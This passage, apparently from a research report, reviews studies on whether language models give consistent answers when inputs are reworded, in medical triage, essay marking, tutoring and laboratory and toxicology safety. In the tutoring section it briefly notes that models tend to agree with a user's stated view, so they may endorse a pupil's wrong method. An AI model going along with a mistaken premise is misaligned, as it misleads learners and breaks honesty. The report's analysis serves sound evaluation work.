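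The strict measure helps expose lucky guesses, which an ordinary exam score credits in full. Cocchieri and colleagues gave three of the strongest models the answer options without the questions. The models picked the right option about 40% to 50% of the time in most forms, compared with 25% for random guessing, but they were right in all six multiple-choice forms less than 10% of the time.

Medical training did not reliably help. MedGemma 4B did worse than Gemma 3 4B, the general model of the same size. Llama3-Med42-8B did somewhat better than Llama 3 8B, answering 12.9% of questions correctly in every form, compared with 8.9%. Alkaeed and colleagues also found no clear benefit from medical training when they reworded questions.

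### Typing errors and missing words

About 14% of health searches contain a typing error, according to earlier research cited in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026). Joshi added typing errors to text, replaced words with others that sound similar ("disease" became "decease"), and deleted words, making each kind of change at three strengths. A GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical language model, then labelled the sentiment of tweets and the disease group of medical abstracts. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes.

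The paper's headline is reassuring: performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 scenarios (56%), where "stable" means a loss of less than 5%. The 270 scenarios include several scores for the same set of answers, such as accuracy and precision, so they are not 270 separate experiments. A second table in the paper counts each of the 72 combinations of model, task and damage once:

| Damage | Better | Stable | Lost 5% to 50% | Lost more than half |
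|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The overall picture is similar, but improvements are half as common (7% of combinations, compared with 14%). Deleting words did the most damage, as one would expect, because it can remove the fact the answer depends on. Deletion is not rephrasing, and a changed answer may be the right response.

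One of the improvements shows how an average can mislead. An abstract about gallbladder cancer was labelled "digestive system disease", so the model's classification of it as a tumour counted as an error. When damage to the text obscured the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the digestive label and was marked correct. Joshi suggests that damage can remove a distraction. Here it raised the score, but it did not make the model more useful, because the model no longer identified the cancer.

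The study compared average scores and did not count changed answers, but it gives some reason to think that a few typing errors won't severely reduce a model's performance on simple tasks like these.

### Patients asking whether to seek care

Triage advice is different, because the patient may act on it directly. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes to a patient's message altered the advice from GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones. The messages came from 61 invented cancer cases and from 147 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their health.

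Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages in a hesitant or "colourful" (more dramatic) tone, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. Simple software added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, and put the whole message in capitals or lower case. For each reply, the researchers recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

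The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of their advice would have changed anyway. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the original messages and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. The table shows what remained for advice on managing at home, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
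|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The third column counts unsafe flips, or changes towards the more dangerous answer, such as from "go to hospital now" to "wait and see". The fourth counts the unsafe flips that contradicted clinicians' answers, which were available for only some cases. Typing errors changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but the increase in unsafe flips from typing errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Colourful language had the worst result on every measure in the table. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the extra patients whom the models wrongly told to stay at home.

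Women fared worse than men. When extra spaces were added to the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for women, and under most of the changes they were more likely to wrongly advise women against seeing a clinician. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. The models may therefore be treating writing style as a sign of gender, although the study cannot show which features of a message led to the guess.

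The researchers used typing errors and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little experience of computers, and hesitant language to represent people with health anxiety. No one from these groups wrote any of the altered messages, so the size of the effect for them is a guess. The researchers also used Llama 3 8B to rewrite messages and classify replies, and it was one of the models under test. They checked samples of its output by hand, but its errors could still have added to the measured changes.

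A further test on 1,333 exam-style cases is harder to interpret. When the models saw the whole case at once, diagnostic accuracy fell by 7.0 points with typing errors and by 7.7 points with either lower-case text or a swapped gender. Such different changes are unlikely to lower accuracy by almost the same amount, so we suspect that something common to all the altered versions contributed to the drop.

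### People describing symptoms in their own words

Real people leave out details when they describe a medical problem, while the altered messages keep everything in the original. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each participant read a medical scenario as though it were happening to them at home, then named possible conditions and chose a level of care on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

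| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. They did worse at naming relevant conditions, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

The trial did not isolate rephrasing, and its transcripts suggest that missing information mattered more. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Participants also often left relevant conditions that the models had mentioned out of their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, about twice as often as participants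 named one in their final answers. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

The study's best-known example of inconsistency is a pair of conversations between GPT-4o and two participants who had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain called a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues describe the messages as semantically similar, but only the participant told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly.

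That detail matters because sudden onset is a typical sign of this kind of bleed. The pair therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rephrasing, and some difference in the replies was reasonable. The first reply was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list of relevant conditions. The symptoms the first participant reported were enough to need urgent care. A good reply would at least have asked how the headache began.

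The trial also gives a reason to distrust tests that use simulated patients. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient and use everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of the real participants. Paraphrases written by a language model could well have the same weakness.

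All three models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better when given the full scenario. Better advice for users is less certain, because they would still decide what to tell the model.

### How much harm wrong advice could do

*First, do NOHARM* measures how badly a wrong answer could harm a patient, which a flip rate does not. The study does not test rephrasing. Wu and colleagues based 100 cases on real requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Panels of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

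Twenty recent models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources wrote plans for these cases. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm if someone followed the plan without question. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system's plans. The clinical tools made the fewest such errors.

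More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the plan left out something the patient needed. Most tests of rephrasing compare single answers such as "Yes" and "No", so they could not detect an omission from a plan. If a new wording led a chatbot to drop one urgent blood test from a list of eight recommendations, the reply would look much the same. To detect the loss, a test would have to compare the recommended actions one by one.

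Wu and colleagues included 1,000 variants of the cases. For each case, specialists chose ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that altered the presentation but not the correct advice. Every model did worse on the variants, but the clinical tools declined less than the general models. Because the variants change details of the case, they are more like the irrelevant reports in Restrepo's experiment than like a reworded question.

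Multiplying a flip rate of 10% by a severe-harm rate of 10% does not show that rephrasing seriously endangers one patient in a hundred. The flip rate comes from yes/no questions about X-rays, and the harm rate comes from written treatment plans. Flips may also be concentrated on borderline cases, where either answer does little damage, or on difficult cases, where a mistake is worst. Measuring the risk would require rewording cases like Wu's without changing their content, then rating the harm of each plan that changed.

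A doctor may also catch a potentially harmful error before it affects a patient. In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they often left out good recommendations that the model had made. So doctors presumably leave out some dangerous advice too, but a patient who asks a chatbot at home has no doctor to check the answer.

### Doctors change their answers too

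Medical training does not remove the effect of framing. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, along with patients and students, to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the equivalent chance of dying. The physicians were choosing for themselves, so the experiment does not show how they would have treated patients.

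Clinicians and models seem to respond to different changes in a case. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared their decisions on cases that differed in the patient's gender, the style of the language or the format. Models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when gender or style changed. Clinicians recommended fewer resources and more self-care when they read a case as a summary or as a conversation with a chatbot. These formats can obscure or understate clinical information, so some of the clinicians' changes may have been justified.

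*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same group as *The Medium is the Message*, offers the most direct comparison of physicians and models. It collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and about 226,000 answers from five models. The cases had versions in which gender was swapped or removed, and those written as patient messages also had versions with a colourful or hesitant tone. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The answer key was the majority vote of three physicians on the original version, which slightly raises the physicians' scores because their own votes helped to set the key.

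On the original cases, GPT-4o's answers matched the answer key 91.7% of the time and the doctors' answers matched it 90.5% of the time. With colourful language, accuracy fell by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B, while the doctors' accuracy fell much less than GPT-4o's. MedGemma-27B's accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points, but it was the least accurate model on the original cases.

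To allow for rewrites that had changed the case itself, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the four kinds of rewrite:

| | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
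| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The first row is not evidence that doctors are more consistent than the models, because the selection removed every case in which the doctors' majority verdict changed. In the other rows, rewrites that did not change that verdict still made the models less accurate, slightly for three and substantially for the other two.

In the earlier study, from 2025, models recommended less care for the altered messages than for the originals. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, by contrast, most models recommended more unnecessary care than doctors did, and rewording often made this worse. The two results are compatible because the 2025 study compared each model's advice with its own advice on the original messages, while *Sense and Sensitivity* compared it with doctors' advice. The studies also tested mostly different models. Unnecessary visits and tests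 are usually less dangerous than missed emergencies, but they use up appointments that other patients need.

Some inconsistency in a model's answers is excusable, because a rule that allowed no changed answers would hold models to a stricter standard than physicians are held to.

It does not excuse a model that gives worse advice because a patient sounds dramatic, when doctors who read the same message would not. A widely used model also applies the same tendency to everyone who writes dramatically, while a doctor who is put off by that tone affects his or her own patients, and a second doctor may react differently. If women or people with limited English more often write in a style that the model handles badly, they will get worse advice wherever people use that model, and a second opinion from it is unlikely to help them.

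## Education: marking and tutoring

When a model marks an essay, it reads the pupil's text alongside instructions from a teacher or exam board, usually with a rubric (a description of what earns each mark). The mark can therefore change if the same instructions, or the same correct idea in the essay, are worded differently. In tutoring, the pupil writes the question, so its wording affects what the pupil learns.

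### Instructions to the model

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared short and long instructions on three sets of essays. The short instructions gave only the names of the traits to be scored and the scale, while the long ones added the full rubric. ASAP 2.0 contains 24,728 essays by American school pupils, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by learners of English, with separate scores for six traits such as cohesion and grammar. DREsS has 8,487 essays, also by learners of English, with scores for content, organisation and language.

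Kucia and colleagues ran five open models at temperature zero and compared their scores with the consensus of human markers. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which, like Fleiss' kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement but counts large differences for more than small ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five:

| Essays | Agreement, short instructions | Agreement, full rubric | Average difference from human score, short | Average difference, full rubric |
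|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.32 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| DREsS | 0.41 | 0.39 | −0.19 | −0.34 |

The full rubric improved agreement for all five models when they gave one overall score, but reduced it for all five on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, agreement fell for two models, rose slightly for two and did not change for one. Kucia and colleagues suggest that a long rubric for several traits imposes too many requirements at once, but they did not test that explanation. The full rubric contains information that the short instructions lack, so the comparison shows how much the choice of instructions matters but does not isolate the effect of rephrasing.

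Part of the difference may come from the format of the scores. On ASAP 2.0, Llama 3.1 70B matched the human score exactly for 17% of essays with the short instructions and 47% with the full rubric. If the model had given only whole-number scores with the short instructions, missing the human score on 83% of essays would have meant an average error of at least 0.83 points. The reported error was 0.73, so some of its scores must have been fractional, although the instructions asked for whole numbers.

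The models' scores fell furthest below the human markers' on the mechanics of writing. With the short instructions, Llama 3.1 70B scored cohesion in ELLIPSE 0.12 points below the human markers and grammar 1.04 points below, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap on grammar was consistent enough to detect from a sample of five essays. A model's average can be close to the human average even when their scores for individual essays differ. For content in DREsS, the model with the full rubric was only 0.02 points from the human average, but agreement on individual essays was 0.41.

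Changing how the prompt describes the marker's attitude can increase a model's marking errors far more than changing the length of the rubric. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, used a programming exam taken by 570 students, with two people marking every script. When the default instructions described the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant", the best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 out of 35. When the researchers substituted a harsher description, the error of 14 of the 17 open models rose to 8 marks or more, and Llama 3.1 8B gave an average mark of zero. The leading commercial models were less affected, but GPT-5.5's error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

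The harsher description told the model to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit for work that did not run. This contradicts a rubric that awards partial marks, so the description changed the meaning of the instructions. In a test closer to rephrasing, Habibullah and colleagues kept both orders and changed only the adjective before "teaching assistant", for example from "strict" to "fair". The error changed by 0.94 to 2.15 marks across five models, in no consistent direction.

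The effect of an instruction also does not carry over reliably from one exam to another, so a teacher who finds a good wording for one exam has to test it again on the next. On a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, the harsher description made seven of the 17 open models more accurate, because they had been marking too generously.

The latest model's scores in these essay-scoring studies also depended heavily on what its instructions contained. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026), adding 12 marked examples to the rubric raised GPT-5.1's agreement with human scores on 450 ASAP 2.0 essays from 0.57 to 0.72.

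### Whether the rubric controls the score

A rubric with separate criteria for grammar and vocabulary relies on the marker being able to judge them separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate judgements in the internal activations of 25 small open models, using 75 answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English. They had another model weaken 26 strong answers on one criterion at a time, producing 104 weakened versions. Two trained markers, working separately, correctly identified the weakened criterion every time. For each criterion, the researchers used the difference between the activations for the strong and weakened versions as a direction they could add to the model's activations during marking.

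For five of the six criteria, adding the direction for that criterion raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points when an answer had been weakened on it. Adding the direction for a different criterion raised the score almost as much, on average only 0.007 points less, or about 2% of the effect. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect on the score.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control for all the criteria. This is limited evidence against rubrics because the models gave a single overall score, which better vocabulary could reasonably raise even when the weakness was in grammar. Human markers also let a general impression influence their marks for separate criteria. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the correlation between their scores and human ones was typically about 0.41. Still, a school that buys a system with separate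 marks for grammar and vocabulary should check that the grammar mark falls when only the grammar gets worse.

### How pupils word a correct answer

For short factual answers, the pupil's wording seems to matter little on average. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) altered pupils' answers to science questions and had Qwen 2.5 72B mark them. Paraphrasing hardly changed the model's accuracy. Synonym swaps reduced it the most, but some changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a lower mark could have been right. Because the study compared average accuracy, it could have missed changes to individual marks that cancelled out.

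Essays are more vulnerable. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two models not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. The essays lost marks anyway, out of 10:

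| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant loss, which was 0.40 marks. A pupil who wrote "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" had still solved the equation, and the models could check the solution.

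The essay results are based on 20 questions, and no human marked the rewritten versions. The arguments in some informal essays may have been less precise than in the originals, which would justify part of the drop in marks. Whether a lower mark is fair also depends on the exam, since an English exam should give marks for grammar, while a history exam might reasonably give none.

Human markers also show this bias. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found that native speakers of Japanese rated non-native writing lower and that six models did the same, though somewhat less strongly. Both marked it down most for fluency. Replacing a human marker with a model might therefore reduce the penalty in some cases but would not remove it.

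The language of the whole answer can also affect its score. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that models gave systematically different scores to the same content in 23 languages. A common test of such models checks whether they prefer the better of two answers. It does not detect this problem because both answers are in the same language, so the shift affects them equally. A school that used one pass mark for pupils writing in different languages would therefore treat them unequally, even if its model did well on that test.

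### Splitting up the variation in marks

Suppose a language model gives three essays 10, 12 and 14 marks under one wording of the instructions. If it gives them 9, 11 and 13 under another wording, the marking is harsher but the essays stay in the same order. If it gives them 12, 10 and 14, the average stays the same but the first two essays swap places. Generalizability theory, a statistical method that language testers have long used for human markers, separates these effects.

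The method needs marks for every essay from several models, each with several wordings of the instructions and several repeated runs. It then divides the variance of the marks (a measure of how far they spread) into parts. One part comes from real differences between essays. Others come from wordings or models that are harsher overall, from wordings or models that put the essays in a different order, and from chance variation between runs. When the purpose is to rank pupils, the reliability of a mark is

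G = V(essays) / (V(essays) + E)

where V(essays) is the variance between essays and E is the variance from everything that changes their order. With w wordings, m models and r runs of each combination,

E = V(essay × wording)/w + V(essay × model)/m + V(essay × wording × model)/(w × m) + V(runs)/(w × m × r)

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with 120 short pieces of writing, four wordings, three models and five runs, marked from 0 to 5. The marks are simulated, so they show how the method works and say nothing about any real model:

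| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 1.089 |
| Wordings change the order of essays | 0.052 |
| Models change the order of essays | 0.154 |
| Particular combinations of wording and model change the order | 0.072 |
| Differences between runs | 0.108 |

With one wording, one model and one run, E is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, and G is 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74. Running the same model five times with the same wording divides only the last term by five, raising G to 0.78. Four marks from two wordings and two models give a G of 0.88 and cost less than the five repeated runs. Repeated marks in this example agree at about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a school that only repeated the marking would think the marks were more reliable than they are.

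When a pupil must reach a fixed mark, harshness also counts as error. In Kishore's example, it adds 0.139 to the variance of a single mark, bringing the total to 0.525. The typical error is the square root of that total, or 0.72 points on the scale from 0 to 5. With two wordings and two models, the typical error falls to about 0.46 points.

A serious weakness of the method is that if every model prefers the same irrelevant quality under every wording, the calculation treats that preference as a real difference between essays. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated marks, and the reliability figures did not reveal it. It appeared only in a comparison with human marks, where the models added 0.23 points more than people did for each extra 9.5 words or so. The method would also miss a shared dislike of informal English.

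Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared the marks that two trained examiners and seven models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, gave to 120 pieces of writing by 30 American students of Chinese. With two markers and two tasks of each type, reliability was 0.81 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models. The models differed less than the examiners in overall harshness but disagreed more about which students were better. One examiner combined with two models was more reliable than three models. The study did not vary the wording of the instructions, and newer models may do better.

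### How consistent human markers are

Exam boards in England check examiners by mixing answers that senior examiners have already marked into the ones they are given to mark. Examiners cannot tell which answers these are. If an examiner's mark is within an agreed tolerance of the senior examiners' "definitive" mark, the examiner carries on marking. Otherwise the board may advise the examiner, retrain them or stop them from marking.

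Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million of these and similar checks from summer 2017 to estimate how often pupils receive the grade that the definitive marks would have given them. Their report for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, *Marking consistency metrics*, puts the chance at 96% for a mathematics qualification and 52% for one in English language and literature. The chance of receiving that grade or one next to it was above 95% in every qualification. Matching that grade exactly is a strict standard, because some essays could fairly receive more than one mark.

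Earlier studies from several countries found that markers of six-mark questions agreed exactly 46% to 75% of the time and to within one mark 87% to 98% of the time. Rhead and colleagues found similar rates among examiners in England.

On some exams, models now agree with human markers about as closely as human markers agree with each other. In the programming exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, the two human marks differed by an average of 2.61 out of 35, while the best model's error was 1.64. This comparison favours the model because its error was measured against the average of the two human marks, which is steadier than either mark alone. However, the model still did better in a test designed to correct for this.

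Results in mathematics are similar. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark 1,752 handwritten scripts from a Belgian entrance exam for engineering courses. For each question, the model decided which of several criteria the answer met, and ordinary software added up the marks. The model's marks differed from human marks by 4.7% to 7.1% of the scale on average, and repeated runs differed by only 1.4%. Schaus and Ronval did not test how rewording the criteria would affect the marks.

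*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found very low agreement between models and human markers on university essays, and low agreement among the models, even after averaging three marks for each essay.

Teachers cannot safely judge how well a model will mark a question by how easy they find it to mark themselves. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 published results on ten short-answer questions for schoolchildren and found that how hard a question was for people to mark did not predict how well models marked it. Some of the easiest questions for people were among the hardest for models. Young children's spelling may be part of the reason, since a person can often read a phonetic spelling that is rare in a model's training text.

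### One mark near a grade boundary

Suppose a paper is worth 100 marks and a grade requires 60. Suppose also that marking errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 marks, near the top of the range that Rhead and colleagues report for physics qualifications. The table gives the chance that a pupil who deserves the grade misses it, first when marking is neither harsh nor lenient overall and then when a change in the instructions makes it one mark harsher:

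| Mark the pupil deserves | Chance of missing the grade | Chance with marking one mark harsher |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 23% | 40% |
| 63 | 4% | 11% |
| 65 | 0.3% | 1.2% |

An average error of one mark in a hundred is negligible for most pupils, but it nearly doubles the risk of a lower grade for the pupil on 61. If 2% of pupils fall on each mark and the paper has five grade boundaries, marking everyone one mark lower would give about 10% of them a lower grade.

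An exam board that notices a uniform shift in marks can cancel it by lowering the grade boundaries, but this doesn't work when the shift affects only some pupils. If the paper included one 10-mark essay and a pupil who deserved 61 lost 1.9 marks on it for informal language (the worst result that Jadhav and colleagues found), the pupil would have a 58% chance of missing the grade. Lowering the boundary would help that pupil but also raise the grades of others who had lost nothing.

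### What a pupil's wording does to an explanation

A tutor should not give every pupil the same reply. Suppose one pupil asks "How do I add 1/2 and 1/3?" and another asks "When I add 1/2 and 1/3, why do I add the tops and add the bottoms?" The answer is 5/6 in both cases, but the second question rests on a mistake. A good tutor would point out that this method gives 2/5, which is less than 1/2. A model that went along with the question would teach the pupil to justify a wrong method. This is a realistic risk because models tend to agree with a user's stated view, as an earlier section described.

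A pupil with limited English who writes "Ben have 12, Ali 5 less, how many Ali?" may need shorter sentences, but needs the same mathematics as a fluent classmate. If the model replies only "12 − 5 = 7" to this pupil but also explains the reasoning to the classmate, both answers are correct, but only the classmate learns how to solve the next problem. A test that checked only the final answer would count the two replies as consistent.

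Some evidence suggests that models adjust their teaching to the kind of pupil they appear to be helping. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of automated feedback on writing, cites research in which models chose stereotyped learning material according to a pupil's race, disability, income or national origin. It also describes a general preference for standard academic English, which disadvantages multilingual pupils. Jadhav and colleagues cite a study of nine models that changed the difficulty and framing of explanations for different groups. Most of this research gave the models explicit labels or other cues to identity, so it does not show how much a pupil's phrasing alone would change an explanation.

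In an example from Hardy, ChatGPT marked the same piece of work by an eight- or nine-year-old twice, with one word of the prompt changed so that the pupil was "White" in one version and "Black" in the other. It gave the "White" pupil 1 out of 2 and wrote of "some attempt to convey the story", but gave the "Black" pupil 0 and wrote of "significant issues". A single pair of replies cannot rule out chance variation between runs, but a teacher who asked once would have seen only one of the two marks.

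Feedback can also be specific without being correct. Schaus and Ronval gave a model judge one paragraph of feedback and five exam scripts, and the judge picked the script it was written about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The feedback was clearly about the individual pupil's work, but the test did not measure whether the advice was correct or whether anyone learned from it.

A fuller test of a tutor would present the same problem as pupils with different levels of English and different misunderstandings would word it. Teachers would judge whether each reply corrected the mistake and explained the method, and the pupils would later attempt a similar problem without help. This attempt matters most, since a pupil can copy a correct answer without learning from it.

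### Lost learning and decisions that are hard to reverse

A wrong explanation seldom causes immediate injury, but its effects can build up. Suppose 30 pupils each ask a tutor 20 questions, and 10% of the 600 explanations are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, each pupil gets two wrong explanations, and a teacher or classmate may well correct them. If all 60 errors go to six pupils whose phrasing the model handles badly, half of the explanations those pupils get are wrong. The tutor is 90% accurate in both cases. The six pupils are also likely to find it hardest to notice the problem, because a pupil who has learned a wrong method will apply it with confidence.

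Most of this harm can be reversed if someone finds it in time. A teacher can explain a topic again or correct a homework mark the next day. Errors in admissions and qualifications are much harder to correct, because another institution acts on the result. The scripts that Schaus and Ronval used came from an exam that applicants must take to study civil engineering in French-speaking Belgium. In England, as Tes points out, a college place can depend on whether a pupil gets a 3 or a 4 in GCSE English, one of the exams that pupils take at about 16. A pupil who wins an appeal after the course has started may have to wait a year.

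Few grades change on appeal. According to Schools Week, pupils and schools appealed 2,655 of 6.8 million grades in one recent year, and 705 changed. These figures exclude reviews of marking, which come before an appeal. They also concern human marking, since Ofqual's rules did not allow AI as the sole marker when Williamson (2026) wrote *Principles of AI use in marking*. A mark affected by wording would be especially hard to challenge, because a pupil can ask for a second mark but cannot tell whether the same argument in more formal English would have earned a higher one. A second mark from the same model with the same instructions would probably repeat the first.

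## Safety-critical work, emergencies and automated action

A wrong answer in a laboratory or during an emergency call can cause permanent injury before anyone can correct it, unlike most mistakes in teaching. Yet researchers have tested rephrasing much less in laboratory and emergency work than in health care or education. Most studies in these settings measure how often a model is right, or how much its answers vary when someone repeats the same request.

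### Laboratory hazards

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 164 laboratory robot tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras. The tasks have four levels of risk. The robot may carry out a harmless task alone, but it must check its work on a low-risk task, stop and alert someone at moderate risk, and refuse at high risk. The models answered multiple-choice questions about each scene and, in a freer format, had to name the hazards and plan the robot's actions.

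| | Multiple choice | Naming hazards and planning | Judged moderate or high risk correctly | Underestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0% | 87.3% | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 77.1% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 67.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 70.0% | 28.6% |

Multiple-choice scores predicted safety poorly. OpenAI's o3 did better than GPT-4o on those questions but underestimated the danger far more often. Sun and colleagues cite o3 as an example of how reasoning improves risk assessment, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 54.3%. GPT-5.2 helped to write the tasks, which may have given it an advantage.

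Newer models still make many mistakes. *LabOPBench* (2026) reports two scores for each model on 21 questions about experiment safety. GPT-5.5 scored 42.9% and 50.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.3% and 40.5%. Claude scored above 85%, however, on questions about experiment notes. With only 21 safety questions, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to rank the models.

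These scores measure accuracy, not consistency under rephrasing. An unsafe flip would also produce an underestimate of danger, but the scores don't show how many underestimates a different wording would have prevented, or how many correct refusals it would have reversed.

### A safe daily dose of a chemical

To set a limit for a chemical, toxicologists often start from the highest dose that did no harm in animal studies, expressed per kilogram of body weight. They scale it to the weight of a person and divide by safety factors, for example to allow for differences between animals and people. Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, asked ChatGPT to do this for acetyl tributyl citrate, a chemical that makes plastics flexible. They used GPT-5 in late 2025, repeated the work with GPT-5.2, and saw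 the same overall behaviour. The table gives the limits that ChatGPT produced over several runs:

| Request | Daily limit for one person |
|---|---|
| One short request | 5, 20, 100 and 300 mg |
| Detailed steps, with ChatGPT finding the evidence | about 20 to 300 mg |
| Detailed steps, with only the documents supplied | about 14, 25 and 100 mg |

ChatGPT usually started from either 100 or 300 mg per kilogram, depending on how it interpreted the animal studies. These doses differ only threefold, so most of the sixtyfold range from 5 to 300 mg must come from the safety factors. For a person who weighs 50 kg, a starting dose of 100 mg per kilogram is 5,000 mg. A safety factor of 50 would give a limit of 100 mg, and a factor of 1,000 would give 5 mg.

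Human experts also disagree about this chemical. The European Food Safety Authority started from 100 mg per kilogram and set a limit equivalent to 50 mg a day for a 50 kg person, while other assessments started from 300 mg per kilogram, so some of the variation in ChatGPT's answers reflects a scientific dispute. But a company that asked ChatGPT once could have received a limit six times as high as the European one, or a tenth of it, without learning that asking again could produce a different answer.

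Bassan and colleagues tested repeated requests and different kinds of instructions, but not rephrasing. They made no systematic comparison, so the narrower range with supplied documents could be partly due to chance. The limit varied even when the detailed instructions were identical, so a rephrasing test would need many runs of each wording to detect any additional effect of rephrasing.

### People who disclose thoughts of self-harm

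In 2025, McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 hypothetical questions into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly.

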